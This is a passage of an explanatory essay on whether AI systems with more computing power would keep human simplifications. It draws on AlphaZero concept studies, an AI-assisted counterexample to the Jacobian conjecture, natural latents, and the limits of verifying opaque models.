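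A stricter test would use networks of different types that learn from separate recordings by different instruments, such as cameras and sonar, without captions or labels from people. Researchers could then try model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. If stitching worked for networks with so little in common, the most likely explanation would be shared structure in the world. Even this result would not show that the structure is simple, because the shared representation might still take billions of bits to describe.

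## What follows for advanced AI systems

The three accounts make different predictions about an agent with far more computing power than any person has. On the reasoner-side account, the agent would drop human simplifications. On the world-side account, it would keep them, because the structure they capture is there for every reasoner. On the joint account, it would keep some, drop others and add many that no person could hold in mind.

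### More computation, more data, more memory

The descriptions such an agent uses also depend on which of its limits has loosened. Extra computing steps let it use descriptions that take longer to run, as weather forecasters did when faster computers allowed smaller grid cells. The new description may be longer or shorter than the old one. In the invented figures for the Game of Life, as the computing budget grows, the description changes from a coin toss to a long catalogue of gliders, and then to a short rule.

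Some shortcuts should remain useful after any finite increase in computing power. Rule 128 exactly predicts the large black blocks of rule 146, so an agent interested only in those blocks would waste steps by running rule 146. A finite agent therefore has reason to keep simplifications that lose nothing relevant to its question. It should drop those that sacrifice accuracy for speed once it has enough computing power to do without them. Only reasoners with no limits, such as Dennett's Martians, have nothing to gain from either kind.

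Simple models also help when data is scarce, but this advantage shrinks as data grows. In the earlier example of a slightly curved relationship, a straight line predicts better than a degree-five polynomial until there are about 400 readings, regardless of computing power. An agent with a million readings should use the polynomial. But a more powerful agent doesn't always have more data. Each child grows up only once, and predictions of Dutch births barely improved with data on more than 100,000 people. In such subjects, even a very powerful agent may do best with fairly simple models.

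More memory lets an agent store answers instead of working them out. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions and 18 possible moves. A table listing a best move for every position would take about 27 billion gigabytes at 5 bits per entry. An agent with this table could solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer and would not need the 50-move methods that people learn. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a network represented ellipses instead of forces when its input reached further back along a planet's path.

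No such increase turns a physical agent into an unlimited reasoner. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. At one operation per seed, a one-kilogram computer working at that limit would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try every 256-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need 36 seconds for 256-bit seeds, but about 10^71 years for 512-bit seeds. An agent inside the world also has only part of the world's matter as memory, so it cannot list the state of every particle.

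### Wolfram on bigger brains

In his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asks what would change if a brain had 100 trillion neurons instead of the human brain's 100 billion or so. He thinks brains use pockets of reducibility to avoid simulating everything around them, and that a concept such as "rock" marks one of these pockets. A human language has about 30,000 common words. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of internal patterns that might count as concepts, most of which have no name.

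Wolfram expects a bigger brain to hold more concepts and use more pockets of reducibility, which would let it build more precise models of the world. With more words available, it could communicate with fewer words per message and less grammar. Technical jargon already works this way. It is quick to use but slow to learn, and it makes slightly different ideas harder to express. The bigger brain would still face irreducibility, because no finite brain can keep up with all the computation in nature.

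He also expects bigger brains of the same kind to find the same core laws of physics, because they would still have limited computing power and believe in their own persistence. Beyond the core laws, there are infinitely many pockets to explore, and he thinks human concepts reflect the path history happened to take. Two advanced AI systems could therefore agree about physics but have quite different concepts for much else.

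These predictions fit the joint account, but they are speculation, and some follow from a definition. Wolfram counts a system as brain-like only if it turns a large amount of input into a small stream of decisions, so any such system has to discard detail, however big it is. He leaves open whether the millions of patterns inside networks are useful concepts or incidental results of compression. An AI system can also use ordinary programs to run irreducible processes step by step, so it isn't confined to the pockets of reducibility its network has found.

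### What AlphaZero kept and what it added

AlphaZero, which plays chess better than people do, learned the game without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations its network learned. The world-side account predicts this, since people and AlphaZero play by the same rules.

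In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, given by a vector v. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Each step of a continuation gets the score v · z, where z lists the activity of the network's units. For each pair of a preferred continuation and a worse one, they looked for a v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at every step.

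To find out which candidates were teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations without any verbal explanation, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

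| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other positions, so the grandmasters may have improved partly by learning to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty.

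The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness later made it possible to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players learn to avoid such exchanges because they count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces together as six. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero puts less emphasis on these values.

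AlphaZero therefore seems to have kept many human concepts while relying less on one of the best-known human simplifications, as the joint account predicts. But the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, because Schut and colleagues discarded any candidate concept that the weaker network failed to learn from examples. The discarded candidates may include knowledge too intricate to teach, as well as patterns that apply to only one position.

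### Rewriting machine mathematics

In mathematics, people have begun to rewrite results that AI systems found. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn, for example, three complex numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible.

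The counterexample is easy to check. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes that it still looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had about 1,300 non-constant terms, and all of them cancel, even though three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

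Tao's explanation, which draws on earlier geometric ones, starts from the fact that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product L₁L₂L₃ of three linear factors, so it can come from three different pairs: L₁ and L₂L₃, L₂ and L₁L₃, or L₃ and L₁L₂. Someone who knows only the cubic cannot tell which pair produced it. But if the two polynomials in a pair share no root, a small change to them moves each root only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear one. If a further condition also rules out pairs that differ only in scale, multiplication is reversible locally but not globally.

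The last step is to find a three-dimensional family of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one family works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the original formula, but not its coefficients.

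The counterexample is already simple in the sense that it fits on three lines and is quick to check. Tao's explanation is much longer and is not needed to verify the result, but it reduces the number of coincidences that a reader has to accept and suggests where to look for similar maps. Only limited reasoners gain from the explanation, and they include machines. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, so a program searching for others would also need some way to narrow the search. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

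An AI system can also build on a person's proof, as *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) describes. Its author had proved a limit on how much information is needed to certify the lowest-weight way to split a network in two, but only for networks in which every pair of points is linked. The proof treated small and large pieces separately. GPT-6 Astra extended the result to all networks, also using two cases, so it kept a simplification that a person had devised.

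However, nobody can count on finding a short explanation. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but their proof needed thousands of computer checks that no mathematician could repeat by hand. In Geekweek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish article from November 2026, the computer scientist Mikkel Thorup calls it a disease to believe that such a simple statement must have a simple proof, and guesses that at least a thousand mathematicians have caught it.

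Logic shows that this belief is wrong in general. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then try every proof up to that length to decide whether a statement is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for the usual axioms of arithmetic. Some short theorems therefore have only enormously long proofs from those axioms, and some of these proofs will be too long for any given machine as well as for people.

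### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Tao could work on the counterexample because he and the machine shared the language of polynomials. But two agents might explain the same observations with quite different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be recovered from the other's.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable Λ, which is something they infer but do not observe. Two conditions matter:

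- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's, even if Bob's also contains other information.

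For example, suppose a dealer draws a card and writes its colour, red or black, on two slips of paper. The dealer then tosses a coin for each slip and writes the result next to the colour. The colour is a natural latent, because each slip shows it and nothing else connects the slips. If Bob uses a richer variable, such as the colour together with the first coin toss, he can still recover the colour. But if Alice used the richer variable and Bob used only the colour, Bob could not recover the toss. Alice's variable fails the redundancy condition, because the second slip gives no information about the first toss.

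In the general proof, any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and redundancy makes Alice's variable part of that shared information. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since both meet the mediation condition. Alice's variable is recoverable from each only if it meets the redundancy condition.

In practice, variables usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in redundancy as the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after someone sees one of the parts. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two majorities usually agree, so someone who sees only the second batch has on average just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's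 bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, chunks that are far apart are nearly independent. Even an agent that described a chunk by listing its molecules would have the information needed to work out the temperature. This supports the view that simple descriptions reflect the structure of the world, because the information is available whichever variable an agent chooses.

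However, the theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, and agents with very different computing power may not. Suppose someone splits the million-bit output of a pseudorandom generator into two halves. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power that knows the generator, the seed is a natural latent, because either half almost certainly determines the seed and nothing else connects the halves. To a bounded reasoner, the halves look like unrelated strings of coin tosses. An advanced AI system might likewise find connections that people cannot detect, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that human concepts capture them.

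Even when Alice's and Bob's predictions agree, translating between their variables may take too much computation. If Alice's variable is a pair of large primes and Bob's is their product, Bob's variable determines Alice's, but factoring the product may be infeasible. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and many pairs of parts have no natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that different minds will often settle on natural latents where they exist. They cite the convergence of neural networks, though other researchers dispute its extent and cause. They also argue that a system with limited bandwidth benefits from using the smallest variable that connects two observations. On this argument, the structure of the world makes a shared simplification possible, and agents' limits give them a reason to use it.

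### Checking what people cannot follow

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys asked how humans can understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed their abilities. He called a process opaque to a person who does not know every step that matters to its result. A large weather simulation, for example, can be opaque to the people who wrote all its code. He called a process essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know all those steps.

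In mathematics, people can often check a result without following how a machine found it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day the counterexample was announced. A proof checker tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. Once people trust the checker, they can use it on proofs too long for anyone to read, though they still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

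Physicists have no such checker for a model learned from data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) reports that a full simulation of a particle detector takes one to ten seconds per collision, and that an analysis may need 10^9 to 10^10 simulated collisions, which would take a single processor 30 to 3,000 years. Learned models can be 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. Classical statistical methods often come with mathematical guarantees, but these are impractical for networks as large as modern ones, so physicists have to test the networks after training. A network may produce individual collisions that look realistic but get their overall distribution wrong, which could lead physicists to announce a false discovery. Physicists also cannot feasibly prove that a network will keep working in every relevant new situation.

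A simple explanation of an AI system is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could give people a rough account of its thinking in terms they understand, but people could not tell from that account alone what it left out. The regularity lemma provides simple stand-ins that can pass a limited reasoner's tests and still predict poorly, and an explanation of an AI system could have the same flaw.

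People can make this less likely by using the explanation to predict the system's behaviour in new cases, much as Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters new puzzles. They can also run tests with other AI systems, but they must then decide how far to trust those systems. Explanations should work best where the system relies on something like temperature, which people can recover from many descriptions. If the system relies on millions of special cases, any summary short enough for a person to read will leave most of them out, and people will have to judge the system mainly by its results.
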